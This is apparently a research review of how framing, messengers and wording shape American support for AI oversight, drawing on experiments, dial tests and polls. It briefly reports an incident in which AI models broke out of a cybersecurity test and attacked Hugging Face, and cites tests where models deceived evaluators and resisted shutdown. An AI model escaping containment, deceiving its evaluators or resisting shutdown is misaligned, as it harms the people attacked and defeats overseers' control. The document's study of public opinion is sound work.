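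The frames would divide voters by party only if Democrats and Republicans rated the considerations differently. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of American state legislatures by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, describes how this can happen. A new issue has no obvious party side, but politicians can define it as part of an older problem on which the parties already disagree, such as policing or consumer protection. Voters and legislators can then apply their existing loyalties to it. Presenting AI as a novel problem may avoid this. The argument rests on case studies and a survey of 129 legislative offices, about 2% of those invited, so the mechanism is plausible, but the study did not measure a framing effect.

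Chong and Druckman's prediction about competing messages has been tested only weakly on AI. In the 2020 experiment, people who read both sentences averaged 2.55, which was between the averages of the two single-frame groups and not significantly different from either. That fits the theory, but the single frames had moved opinion by only 0.09 in each direction, so there was little effect to cancel. With about 480 people in each group, a difference would have to be roughly 0.12 to be statistically significant, even without correcting for multiple comparisons. The two later experiments on regulation had no group that read both sides.

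One-sided experiments like these probably overstate what a message would do in a contested debate. But participants saw a message only once, while campaigns repeat theirs for months. Researchers also asked for opinions right after the message, so nobody knows how long the changes last.

### Choosing between whole policies

In another type of experiment, the conjoint, researchers show people complete proposals and work out which features they care about. Marketing researchers use it to learn, for example, how much buyers value a phone's battery compared with its price. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) applied it to AI regulation, using a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States.

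Each participant went through these steps:

1. They answered general questions about AI, including whether it needs regulation.
2. They read a short, balanced introduction to the benefits and risks of AI in one area: the workplace, policing or warfare.
3. They saw two proposals for regulating AI in that area, side by side. Each proposal had three features. Its purpose was either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would develop it. It would apply at either the national or the international level.
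4. They chose the proposal they preferred and rated each one from 1 to 7.
5. They did this three times in each of the three areas, so each person judged nine pairs.

A computer chose the features at random, so safety proposals were just as likely as innovation proposals to come from governments, to be international, and so on. The researchers could therefore measure the appeal of safety by the share of safety proposals that people chose, which is called the marginal mean. The marginal means of safety and innovation differed by 12 percentage points. Since people chose exactly half of all proposals, the two means were about 56% and 44%.

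That figure understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of pairs. When the purposes differed, the safety proposal won about 61% of the time. The gaps between governments and firms, and between international and national rules, were about a quarter as large as the gap between safety and innovation.

The American results, from 2,012 people, mostly fit this pattern. Americans' preference for safety was among the three strongest, along with Britain's and Germany's. They preferred to have governments rather than technology firms write the rules, but had no clear preference between national and international regulation. Their average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.40 out of 7, slightly below the British and Chinese averages. Among the Americans, 44% failed an attention check, though the check was hard. Across all countries, the results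 were slightly stronger among people who passed.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that left–right ideology made little difference to any of the three preferences or to general support for regulation. They had predicted that people on the left would favour government rules more, but the difference was modest. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable had a much stronger preference for safety, which suggests that worry about AI matters more than general political outlook.

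This is weaker evidence about American parties than it looks. The researchers measured ideology with three questions on income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, and did not ask about party. They also combined all seven countries, including China and India, and Americans were only 14% of the sample, so the average could easily hide a gap between Democrats and Republicans.

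A conjoint experiment also doesn't strictly measure a framing effect, because a rule meant to strengthen safety and one meant to strengthen innovation are different policies, and people could reasonably expect different things from them. The experiment does show that most people put safety first when they have to choose, even after reading about AI's benefits. People with high incomes, advanced education and professional jobs were about 8 points less likely to do so. Politicians and their advisers mostly belong to that group, so their instincts may be a poor guide to voters' priorities.

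### The missing experiment, and the nearest substitutes

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published experiment that randomly assigned American voters a security, consumer-protection or innovation argument about the same AI oversight policy and reported the results by party. Two related studies are under way, but neither compares arguments for oversight. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, a trial registered in August, Wang (2026) prompts people to think about either their economic or their cultural identity before they answer questions on AI policy, including national security. In *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, Betai and Chen (2025) planned to give people one of six short pieces of information about generative AI and then ask about AI governance.

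Cost is probably part of the reason, because detecting sorting by frame takes many respondents. Wang calculates that 600 participants in three groups would reliably reveal a difference between two identity groups only if it were at least about 0.56 standard deviations. The effect in the 2020 experiment was 0.17. By the same calculation, detecting a party difference of 0.17 with two frames would take about 1,100 people in each combination of party and frame, or more than 4,300 Democrats and Republicans in all. Most of the experiments described here had fewer people and spread them over more groups.

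The closest test of rival arguments about AI involved legislators instead of voters. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* describes how Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails emphasized economic competitiveness and others ethical harms. According to their summary in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), both emphases were equally engaging, regardless of the legislator's party. The field experiment has the strength of involving real politicians, but it measured engagement with emails, not support for a policy. It also took place before AI became a prominent national issue and party leaders took clear positions on it.

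The frames match better in research on climate policy, where researchers have tested whether a national security argument can win over Republicans. *Speaking through security or health*, Eitel's undergraduate thesis at Indiana University, compared that argument with a public health one. Eitel surveyed 1,155 Americans in late 2021 and analysed the answers of the 1,080 who passed an attention check. Each person read an article on climate change as a security threat, an article on its health effects, or no article, and then answered questions about climate policies and risks.

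Democrats and independents were more supportive of climate policy after reading the security article than after reading the health article. Among Republicans, both articles lowered support compared with reading no article, and the health article lowered it more. Eitel had expected the security article to work best on Republicans, who have more confidence in the military than Democrats do. But Republicans may have recognized both articles as climate messages and reacted against them, whatever the argument. The bitter disputes over COVID-19 at the time may also have made the health article less effective.

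The study used a convenience sample with 107 to 128 people in each combination of party and article, so it could have detected only quite large differences between parties. Earlier research reviewed by Eitel had mixed results. The sociologist Aaron McCright and colleagues found in 2016 that a security frame raised Republicans' support for cutting greenhouse gas emissions, although the effect weakened when people also read an argument denying climate change. Chong and Druckman would predict this pattern. Other researchers found that a security frame had no effect on support for environmental regulation, or that it angered people who doubted climate change.

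The comparison with AI is limited because climate change had divided the parties for decades before these experiments, so many Republicans had settled opinions that a single article was unlikely to change. AI oversight has had much less time to become a partisan issue. The security argument is also more direct for AI, because a model that can find software flaws is immediately useful to a hostile government, whereas climate change threatens security through longer chains of events such as drought and migration. These differences suggest that a security frame could do better with Republicans on AI than on climate, although the June poll gave little sign of this.

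## Arguments and messengers tested on conservatives and liberals

Voters who hear an argument about AI usually also learn who the messenger is, whether a person or an institution. A pope, a Republican senator and the head of an AI company could ask for caution in identical words and get quite different reactions.

Three recent projects tested arguments about AI on Americans, and each handled the messenger differently. University of Maryland researchers wrote arguments with no speaker, a conservative think tank removed the names from real quotations, and a firm that tests political messages tried a script that relied on famous executives and then one that did not. The projects measured which arguments people find convincing and, in two of the three cases, how this differs by party or ideology, but none measured framing effects in the strict sense.

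### A vote after ten arguments

The Maryland group, the Program for Public Consultation, surveyed 1,202 adults from 30 July to 7 August 2025 using what it calls a policymaking simulation, which puts respondents in a legislator's position. Kull, Fehsenfeld and Lewitus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explained the method in their report on an earlier round. Experts on each side of the debate reviewed the text to check that the briefing was accurate and that the arguments were the strongest in use. The researchers also tested its readability to make sure someone with a high school education could follow it.

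Each respondent went through these steps:

1. They read a briefing on what AI can do, its benefits, and concerns ranging from biased decisions to systems that humans cannot control.
2. They read that the government can either act after a product has harmed people or try to prevent harm in advance, as it does when it requires tests of new drugs.
3. They read a proposal to test new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or insurance cover. The government, or an independent body it had verified, would run the tests, and a program that failed would not be approved for general use.
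4. They rated ten arguments, alternately for and against, as very convincing, somewhat convincing, somewhat unconvincing or very unconvincing.
5. They rated the proposal from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (very acceptable), and then said whether they favoured or opposed it.

The table shows the share of each group that found each argument very or somewhat convincing. The figures come from the questionnaire in the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

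| Argument | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | All | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **For the test** | | | | | |
| The government should prevent harm, as it does with drugs | 86% | 83% | 74% | 83% | +3 |
| Companies chasing profit cut corners on safety | 84% | 86% | 79% | 84% | −2 |
| AI errors have already hurt people, for example through false accusations of benefit fraud | 84% | 86% | 78% | 84% | −2 |
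| Companies use AI to exploit customers, for example by rejecting insurance claims | 83% | 85% | 72% | 82% | −2 |
| Many AI programs are biased against minorities, older people and women | 79% | 77% | 69% | 77% | +2 |
| **Against the test** | | | | | |
| Too much caution would hurt innovation and raise costs | 57% | 65% | 53% | 60% | −8 |
| The private sector can deal with risks faster than the government | 60% | 69% | 58% | 64% | −9 |
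| Companies are already legally liable for harm | 60% | 66% | 58% | 62% | −6 |
| The market will punish companies that harm customers | 54% | 66% | 54% | 59% | −12 |
| Federal officials would build their own bias into the tests | 69% | 73% | 59% | 69% | −4 |

The arguments in favour convinced an average of 83% of respondents in each party. Even the argument about bias against minorities and women, a theme more common among Democratic politicians, convinced 77% of Republicans. The arguments against convinced an average of 60% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. The researchers did not publish the number of respondents in each party, but their totals imply roughly 500 each, so the margin of error for a party gap on one argument is about 6 points. The gap on the market argument is clearly larger than that, but the gap on the argument about officials' bias is not.

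Republicans in this survey were as open as Democrats to reasons for testing AI, and more open to reasons for leaving it alone. The June 2026 poll showed a similar pattern, with support for oversight leaning Democratic only when the question offered a respectable alternative.

However, at least 53% of respondents must have found both the argument about profit and the opposing one about biased officials convincing, since 84% accepted the first and 69% the second. The share who found an argument *very* convincing separates the two sides better, averaging 41% for the arguments in favour and 21% for those against. Among Republicans, the averages were 43% and 24%.

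In the final vote, 79% favoured the required test, including 84% of Republicans, 81% of Democrats and 63% of independents. Support appeared slightly softer on the acceptability scale, where 70% rated the proposal above 5, the point labelled "just tolerable". Independents were the least enthusiastic, with 52% above that point. They were also the most likely to have heard little or nothing about recent developments in AI (46%, compared with 27% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats).

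Steven Kull, who directs the Maryland group, concluded that people who are wary of regulation are "more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI", according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The ratings support him. But the researchers did not ask for a vote before presenting the arguments or include a control group that skipped them, so it is unclear whether the arguments changed any minds. The simulation does show that a large majority favoured the test after hearing five strong objections to it, which is a harder check on support than the one-sided messages in most framing experiments.

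### A stable total and a reversed party order

The same release reported that support for the test had "barely changed" since 2024, when it was 81%. This is true of total support, but not of support within the parties. The 2024 ratings come from the slides in the Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The first two rows of the table are averages over the five arguments on each side.

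| | Democrats 2024 | Democrats 2025 | Republicans 2024 | Republicans 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found an argument for the test convincing | 88% | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Found an argument against it convincing | 53% | 60% | 59% | 68% |
| Favoured the required test | 88% | 81% | 76% | 84% |
| Favoured government audits of AI already in use | 82% | 78% | 74% | 82% |
| Favoured disclosure of training data to the government | 81% | 76% | 67% | 77% |

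Support for the required test went from 12 points higher among Democrats to 3 points higher among Republicans. That 15-point change is well beyond chance, since its margin of error is about 6 points if the 2024 sample had around 1,500 people from each party. The lead also switched from Democrats to Republicans on the two other proposals.

Democrats found the arguments for the test less convincing than before and the arguments against it more convincing, and their support fell by 7 points, as one would expect. Republicans' support rose by 8 points, which is puzzling because they also found the arguments against the test more convincing and the arguments for it no more convincing.

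The change of president between the surveys may explain the shift. A government test would have been run by the Biden administration in February 2024 and by Trump's in the summer of 2025, so Republicans could have become more comfortable with the idea, and Democrats less, without changing their minds about AI. The samples also changed. The 2024 survey covered 3,610 registered voters from one company's opt-in panel, while the 2025 survey covered adults, registered or not, from several panels. When the Maryland group asked about a similar test in February 2026, with Trump still president, Democrats were again more supportive, by 4 points. The safest reading is that support has been nearly equal in the two parties since 2025, after a clear Democratic lead in 2024.

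Support in 2025 was 74% in the most Republican states and 85% in the most Democratic ones, which is another reason to be cautious about the finding that Republicans are more supportive than Democrats.

Republicans expressed their 84% support a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommends against government regulation of AI, according to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). The researchers did not tell respondents this, so most Republicans probably judged the test without knowing what their own president's plan recommended. The simulation leaves out messengers almost entirely, including party leaders, who could matter most.

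The survey also doesn't account for inattention. It took about 20 minutes, and the researchers removed anyone who rushed through the first quarter at about three times normal reading speed. Only 7.9% of the people invited took part. Most voters will see only a headline or an advertisement, so the 79% is best read as an estimate of what the public would think after some study. The lack of an "unsure" option probably raises the figure too, as in the May 2026 poll.

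Finally, the test is a consumer protection measure, like the one in the group's 2026 poll. A developer of a powerful general model might never have to take it, and four of the five arguments in favour are about companies' greed or ordinary harm to consumers. The result is good evidence that consumer protection appeals to Republicans, but weaker evidence that rules against catastrophe do.

### Five quotations without names

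The Institute for Family Studies, a think tank, tested arguments made by people who are trying to influence the debate. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports on its survey of almost 6,200 Americans, which combined a national sample with larger samples in Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee, Utah and Michigan. Respondents read quotations from five public figures, in random order and without the speakers' names, and said whether they agreed.

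| Speaker | Gist of the quotation | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI should develop moral judgement and make systems that respect justice and life | 60% |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against working people and is putting a rich elite in power | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | AI will greatly improve life by speeding up scientific progress | 38% |
| David Sacks, White House adviser on AI at the time | The United States should clear away red tape to help its companies win | 35% |
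| Marc Andreessen, technology investor | AI may be the best thing civilization has made, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32% |

Removing the names takes away the party cue. A Democrat may like the sentence about a rich elite until she learns that Hawley said it, while a Republican may find it too left-wing until he sees the name. Anonymity also removes any authority or self-interest people attach to the speaker. Altman's optimism about AI might sound better from a scientist with nothing to sell. Removing the names makes respondents react to the words themselves, but in politics people usually know who is speaking.

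Pope Leo had a net favourability (favourable minus unfavourable views) of +37 in an Economist/YouGov poll in late May and early June 2026, the highest of the public figures it covered, according to OSV News. But the Pew Research Center's *More Catholic Democrats than Republicans View Pope Leo Favorably* (2026) reports that favourable views among Catholic Republicans fell from 84% in August 2025 to 72% in June 2026, while unfavourable ones rose from 6% to 22%. Among Catholic Democrats, favourable views slipped from 89% to 84%. At least among Catholics, his name would probably now help an argument for AI safety more with Democrats than with Republicans. A test without names cannot detect that difference, and anonymity was probably imperfect anyway, since a phrase such as "reverence for life" sounds like a clergyman's.

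Comparing the five percentages is also risky because the quotations differ in much more than their attitude to AI. The pope's sentence is about moral judgement, which is hard to object to, and it doesn't call for government action. Andreessen's passage makes several large claims at once, so a person who likes AI but doesn't consider it a moral duty has reason to disagree. None of the five proposes testing or safety rules. Sacks's attack on red tape is the closest to the oversight debate, and it is an argument against oversight.

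Toscano and Stone's figures show that calls for caution were more popular than calls for speed, but that many voters had no firm opinion of either. This is weaker than their conclusion that Americans are sceptical of "accelerationism", the view that the country should develop AI as fast as possible. More people agreed than disagreed with Sacks (35% to 21%) and with Altman (38% to 18%), and they split almost evenly on Andreessen (32% to 31%). More than four in ten took no side on Sacks or Altman.

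The institute that sponsored the poll has campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws, and its staff picked the quotations. They could have chosen a milder industry statement than Andreessen's or a harsher critic than the pope. Toscano and Stone say they worded the questions as neutrally as they could, and they mention that several respondents complained of bias in favour of AI. Those complaints are weak evidence of neutrality, because people who hate a technology may find even a fair question too favourable to it. The quotation results are also national totals with no breakdown by party, so they cannot show whether Hawley's populism or Sacks's appeal to competition divides Republicans from Democrats.

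Another question in the survey comes closer to comparing reasons for the same policy. It asked whether companies should face major fines or penalties in five situations. Support was 70% if an AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, 70% if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. A serious error in a legal case drew 58%, and wrong help with a student's homework drew 43%. Voters were therefore as willing to punish a company for harm to a child as for a threat to national security, and the seriousness of the harm mattered more than its type. In the five Republican-leaning states, support was mostly at or above the national level. Penalties after the fact are a different policy from tests before release, however. (The survey also included a randomised experiment on candidates' positions, which mainly concerns the fight over state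 laws.)

### When the messenger is an AI executive

A dial test can show a campaign which sentences of a speech or advertisement win or lose people. Participants listen to a script, turning a dial up or down as they like or dislike what they hear, and usually discuss it afterwards. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

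Engagious expected a script to work best if it began with problems people already worried about, such as jobs and harm to children, then moved to catastrophic risks, and ended with a call for regulation. In the first round, the case for taking catastrophe seriously rested on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei (the head of Anthropic), who all run companies that build AI. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

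Before the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models had broken out of a cybersecurity test and attacked a real company, Hugging Face, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026). Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now took the future risks seriously. Engagious described the persuasive effect as "sizable".

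Other surveys suggest that AI executives are poor messengers in general. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that people trust independent scientists on AI but not chief executives. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults published by the Future of Life Institute, the sources people trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies and researchers at non-profits, while one in five trusted nobody. But adults who knew least about what AI can do trusted company executives and engineers as much as university researchers, and that group leaned Republican, so distrust of executives is not simply a matter of party. Attributing the argument to Musk didn't make it effective among conservatives either, even though he campaigned for Trump in 2024.

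The change between the rounds may have had more to do with the kind of evidence than with the speaker. The first script relied on warnings from important men, while the second described an actual break-in that people could judge for themselves. Listeners may suspect an executive of exaggerating his product's power, or of wanting rules that would burden smaller rivals, but a break-in is harder to dismiss. If the evidence did matter more, a warning from a trusted scientist might also have failed to persuade conservatives, and an executive who described the break-in might have persuaded them.

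The dial tests cannot show whether removing the executives' warnings helped, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. It added the incident and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't believe of themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing. Any of these changes could have helped. A proper test would have played the incident to some groups with the executives' warnings and to others without them. In the 2025 environmental experiment, crediting a scientist or the news made almost no difference, but neither source was a partisan figure or had a product to sell.

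Group size is also a problem. Engagious did not publish the number of participants, their dial scores or the name of its client. If each of the four groups had 12 people, so that 24 conservatives took part in each round, the share of conservatives whom a script convinced would have a margin of error of about 20 points. A difference between rounds would need to exceed roughly 28 points to be distinguishable from chance. The true margins would be larger because people in a focus group influence one another. Focus groups are good for learning why people react as they do and which phrases confuse them, but they cannot estimate how many voters would react the same way.

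### Specific measures and "more regulation"

In the first round, Engagious noticed that participants supported its six proposed measures whether or not they worried about catastrophic AI risks, which may be the more useful lesson for advocates of oversight. The measures were tests of AI systems by the Energy Department, mandatory reports of dangerous incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does not, and more say for citizens over data centres. The incident made catastrophe more plausible, but participants already supported the measures. This fits the earlier experiments in which messages changed beliefs about AI much more than opinions on regulation.

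Conservatives accepted government action grudgingly in the second round. In both rounds they were more receptive to particular measures than to "more regulation", because they mistrusted bureaucracy. A test or a kill switch has an obvious purpose, but "regulation" may make people think of an agency that grows without limit. The Maryland ratings fit this pattern. The most effective objection there was that federal officials would put their own bias into the tests, and 73% of Republicans found it convincing, but 84% of Republicans still voted for a specific test.

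Many Democrats shared this suspicion, and 69% of those in the Maryland survey found the objection about officials' bias convincing. In the dial tests, some liberals worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them incompetently. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Conservatives mainly feared too much government, while liberals feared a government too weak or careless to control the companies. A proposal with an independent tester might reassure both groups, but none of the three projects compared different testers.

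Engagious also played a "techno-optimistic" script, which promised enormous gains in health, food production and the economy. Participants doubted many of the claims and did not accept that AI would solve its own energy problem or serve as a patient tutor for children. This result may understate the appeal of the case against oversight, because Engagious was looking for a narrative that would win support for safety rules and called this the "opposition" script. In the Maryland survey, where experts from both sides had checked the arguments, majorities of both parties found every objection to the test at least somewhat convincing. Opponents of oversight would presumably write a stronger script, perhaps with more modest claims. In the institute's quotation test, Altman's modest claim about scientific progress was more popular than Andreessen's talk of moral obligation.

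Competition with other countries might be an even stronger argument against oversight. Conservatives in the dial tests were more concerned than liberals that foreign governments, especially China's, would get hold of advanced chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men added that if America regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of those men wanted a binding international agreement rather than no regulation.

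## Safety rules against the race with China

The conservative men in the dial tests who doubted that China would follow American rules were expressing the main argument made in Washington against AI oversight. That argument and the national security case for testing models both start from fear of foreign threats, but opponents of oversight conclude that the government should leave developers alone. Pollsters have set the two arguments against each other many times. About 80% of the public chose safety in several polls, and the public split in one.

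### The case for speed and the reply

People who put speed first argue that the country with the best AI will have the strongest economy and armed forces, and that rules take time and money away from the companies competing to build it. They don't expect China to limit itself, so they think American rules would give China the lead without making anyone safer, because the dangerous systems would come from a rival government instead. President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the country lose its lead, as Swartz (2026) noted in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. The administration's AI Action Plan sets a goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as quoted in RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). In September 2026 Trump again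 answered public concern about AI by saying that the United States must beat China, according to Raw Story's *'People despise Trump' on red hot issue sweeping the nation* (2026).

Supporters of oversight reply that a lead over China does not make the United States secure if its AI systems are unsafe. The AI Policy Institute pointed out in its June report that advanced models have deceived their evaluators and resisted being shut down in controlled tests. People can manage such failures in a chatbot, but perhaps not in a system that runs weapons or a power grid. Supporters also argue that China could steal or exploit a poorly protected American model, so faster American development could end up helping China.

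How much safety rules would affect the race with China depends largely on how long they delay a model compared with the size of the American lead. The 30 days of government access in Trump's June order would matter a great deal if American companies were two months ahead, and very little if they were two years ahead. It also depends on whether China would ever accept limits. If it wouldn't, American tests could still prevent American accidents, but not Chinese ones. Polls can't settle either point. They can only show which way voters lean when the question assumes an answer, usually in a short phrase.

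### Most voters want the lead as well

In RAND's spring 2025 survey of 2,000 people, 72% rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% rated it 10. RAND's researchers concluded that the public agrees that winning the race should be a top national priority, but the survey can't support that conclusion because respondents did not have to give anything up for the lead.

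Support for American leadership in AI is less intense in Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults. American leadership was extremely or very important to 43% (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats), somewhat important to 34%, and not too important or not at all important to 22%. Democrats were more likely to think China is already ahead (43%, against 30% of Republicans), so believing the country is behind does not necessarily make people want to race.

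RAND's researchers also found that people who knew more about AI rated American leadership as more important, but were no more worried about China taking the lead. They infer that the worry comes from general attitudes toward China. If so, an argument about the race brings older opinions on foreign policy, where the parties already disagree, into a debate about AI.

### Why the public chooses caution in one poll and splits in another

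In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group concerned with American competitiveness in technology, asked whether the government should keep its safety rules or develop AI as fast as possible. Vigers and Lall reported the results in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*. Change Research, a polling firm with mostly Democratic and progressive clients, asked a similar question in March 2025 (*How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation*) and a harder one in April 2026 (described by Swartz). The toplines from Fox News (2025) and Fox News (2026) give the exact wording of the two Fox News questions.

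The last two polls on the list are from the same week in September 2026. Goddard (2026) summarized one of them, the Politico Poll, in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. The other, *Trump and AI* (2026), is an online survey of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor.

| Poll | Choice for safety | What the question set against it | Safety / speed | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
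| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules to make AI safe and fair | Slower innovation | 62% / 20% | Majorities of both |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security | Slower development of AI | 80% / 9% | Democrats 88%, Republicans 79% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful development, to address risks within the United States | Rapid advancement, to stay ahead of China and other nations | 80% / 19% | Majorities of both, Democrats more cautious |
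| Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | Majority for rules | More Republicans for than against |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protecting public interests | Slower innovation | 80% / 19% | Democrats 83%, Republicans 77% |
| *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | "Safety" | "Innovation" | 76% / 12% | Democrats 80%, Republicans 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Possibly falling behind | Split | Trump voters keener on the lead |

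Gallup's wording favored safety the most. "Maintain" implies that rules already exist, although the federal government had few that applied to AI models. The option for speed involved "reducing" those rules, and many people would hesitate to remove a protection they would not have demanded. Change Research asked about "strict" rules and offered innovation and competitiveness as reasons to have fewer. Excluding people who were unsure, 90% chose safety in Gallup's survey and 76% in Change Research's. The wording probably accounts for a good part of that difference.

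The Fox question of December 2025 isn't a hard test of support for safety rules, even though it mentions China. It gives China as a reason to choose speed but names no drawback to the careful option, so a voter could reasonably suppose that a careful country would stay ahead anyway. The careful option also promised to deal with effects "within the United States", which makes the choice sound like one between problems at home and a contest abroad. In May, Fox asked about public interests and innovation, without mentioning other countries, and got the same result, 80% to 19%. The two questions differ in too many ways to count as an experiment, but the matching results make it hard to argue that merely mentioning China moves many voters.

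In April 2026, a majority of the 2,702 registered voters polled by Change Research preferred stricter rules even if that might mean giving up the lead to China. Republican support seems to have been weaker than a year earlier, when most Republicans favoured strict rules even if they slowed innovation. In 2026, Swartz wrote only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. He also wrote that voters in 2025 had preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally, but the 2025 wording that the firm published mentions competitiveness only as a benefit of having fewer rules. Unless Swartz meant a separate question, the April 2026 poll was the firm's first real test of the trade-off between stricter rules and competitiveness.

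The Politico question was harder still to agree with because it was about slowing down AI itself. Someone can want a government test before release without wanting the whole industry to slow down. The question also asked whether falling behind was acceptable, which is less comfortable to agree to than calling something a priority.

That is why it isn't contradictory for 63% of the same respondents to see a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. A voter who puts the chance at 2% might call it a real possibility. More importantly, a voter who takes the danger very seriously may think an American slowdown would not reduce it, because China could build the same thing a year later. For that voter, falling behind means facing the same risk with less influence over it. The question does not distinguish these voters from those who simply care more about winning.

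Opinion could also have shifted by September, after Trump had spent months talking about the race, but the *Trump and AI* survey makes this unlikely to be the main explanation. It ran on 15 and 16 September, just as Politico published its poll, and 76% put safety first when the question offered innovation as the alternative and did not mention falling behind.

Chong and Druckman's model, in which an opinion is a weighted sum of considerations, helps to show why the party gap can grow when a question emphasizes the race with China. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican both rate a testing rule at +8 for safety, but the Democrat rates its effect on the race at −2 and the Republican at −8. If a question puts little emphasis on the race, and they give it a quarter of the weight, their opinions are +5.5 and +4, and both support the rule. If the question is mostly about the race, and they give it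 three quarters of the weight, their opinions are +0.5 and −4. Neither has changed their mind about safety or China, but the gap between them has tripled because the second question led them to give more weight to the race, on which they already disagreed.

### Older voters and the mention of China

The two Fox polls show a large difference by age. In May, 88% of voters aged 65 and over put the public interest ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30 (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Fox reports a subgroup only if it has at least 100 people, so a 22-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

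The age pattern reversed in December, when the alternative was staying ahead of China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to want a careful approach. A likely reason is that older people care more about American leadership in AI. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over considered it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

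Framing oversight as a help to China divides voters by age instead of party. Older voters are the strongest supporters of oversight in most polls, including the AI Policy Institute's, but they also seem the most open to this argument. A campaign against safety rules would do well to start with them.

### Two earlier experiments

The oldest experiment on this subject dates from 2018, when few Americans had strong opinions about AI. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, randomly assigned 2,000 Americans to four groups of about 500. One group read a nationalist message, one read about the risks of an arms race with China, one read about common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Everyone then said how far they agreed that the United States should invest more in military uses of AI, and how far they agreed that it should work hard to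 cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of an arms race.

There was almost no relationship between agreeing with the first statement and agreeing with the second. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* reports a correlation of −0.05 between the two answers, on a scale where −1 would mean that they were perfect opposites. The messages barely changed this. The correlation was −0.01 among people who read about common humanity, −0.03 among those who read the nationalist message, and −0.12 among those who read about the risks of an arms race. Even the last figure is not significantly different from the −0.06 in the control group. Americans in 2018 apparently did not see strength and cooperation as alternatives.

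The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group associated with former House Speaker Newt Gingrich, tested the argument about China more directly in 2024. It asked people whether they preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the United States or policies that allow it, then asked again after having them consider the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI.

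| | Before the China argument | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer limits on rapid development | 66% | 50% |
| Prefer rapid development | 19% | 33% |
| Neither or unsure | 15% | 17% |

The margin by which respondents preferred limits to speed fell from 47 points to 17. Few other messages about AI have moved opinion on policy this much, but the method probably exaggerates the effect. Everyone answered the same question before and after being given an argument, and no control group answered twice without it. Respondents also weren't given the counterargument that an unsafe lead in AI is worthless.

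Half of the respondents still wanted limits after hearing only one side. Republicans and Democrats had started with similar support for limits, at 66% and 64%. Later, 47% of Republicans and 37% of Democrats agreed with the argument that Chinese leadership was a greater risk than rapid development at home.

In another 2024 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between being the first country to get extremely powerful AI and a careful approach that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. TIME reported that 75% of each party chose the careful approach. When the institute asked what the United States should do with its advantage, 50% wanted to enforce safety restrictions and testing to stop any country from building a powerful system, and 23% wanted to outpace China as fast as possible. Hawkish voters can support safety rules when the question gives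 them a national security reason to do so.

### Where the parties part

The table puts the questions with published party figures in order of the gap, from the largest Republican lead to the largest Democratic one.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserving the lead over China is a worthwhile goal (Change Research, March 2025) | 53% | 80% | −27 |
| American leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 34% | 54% | −20 |
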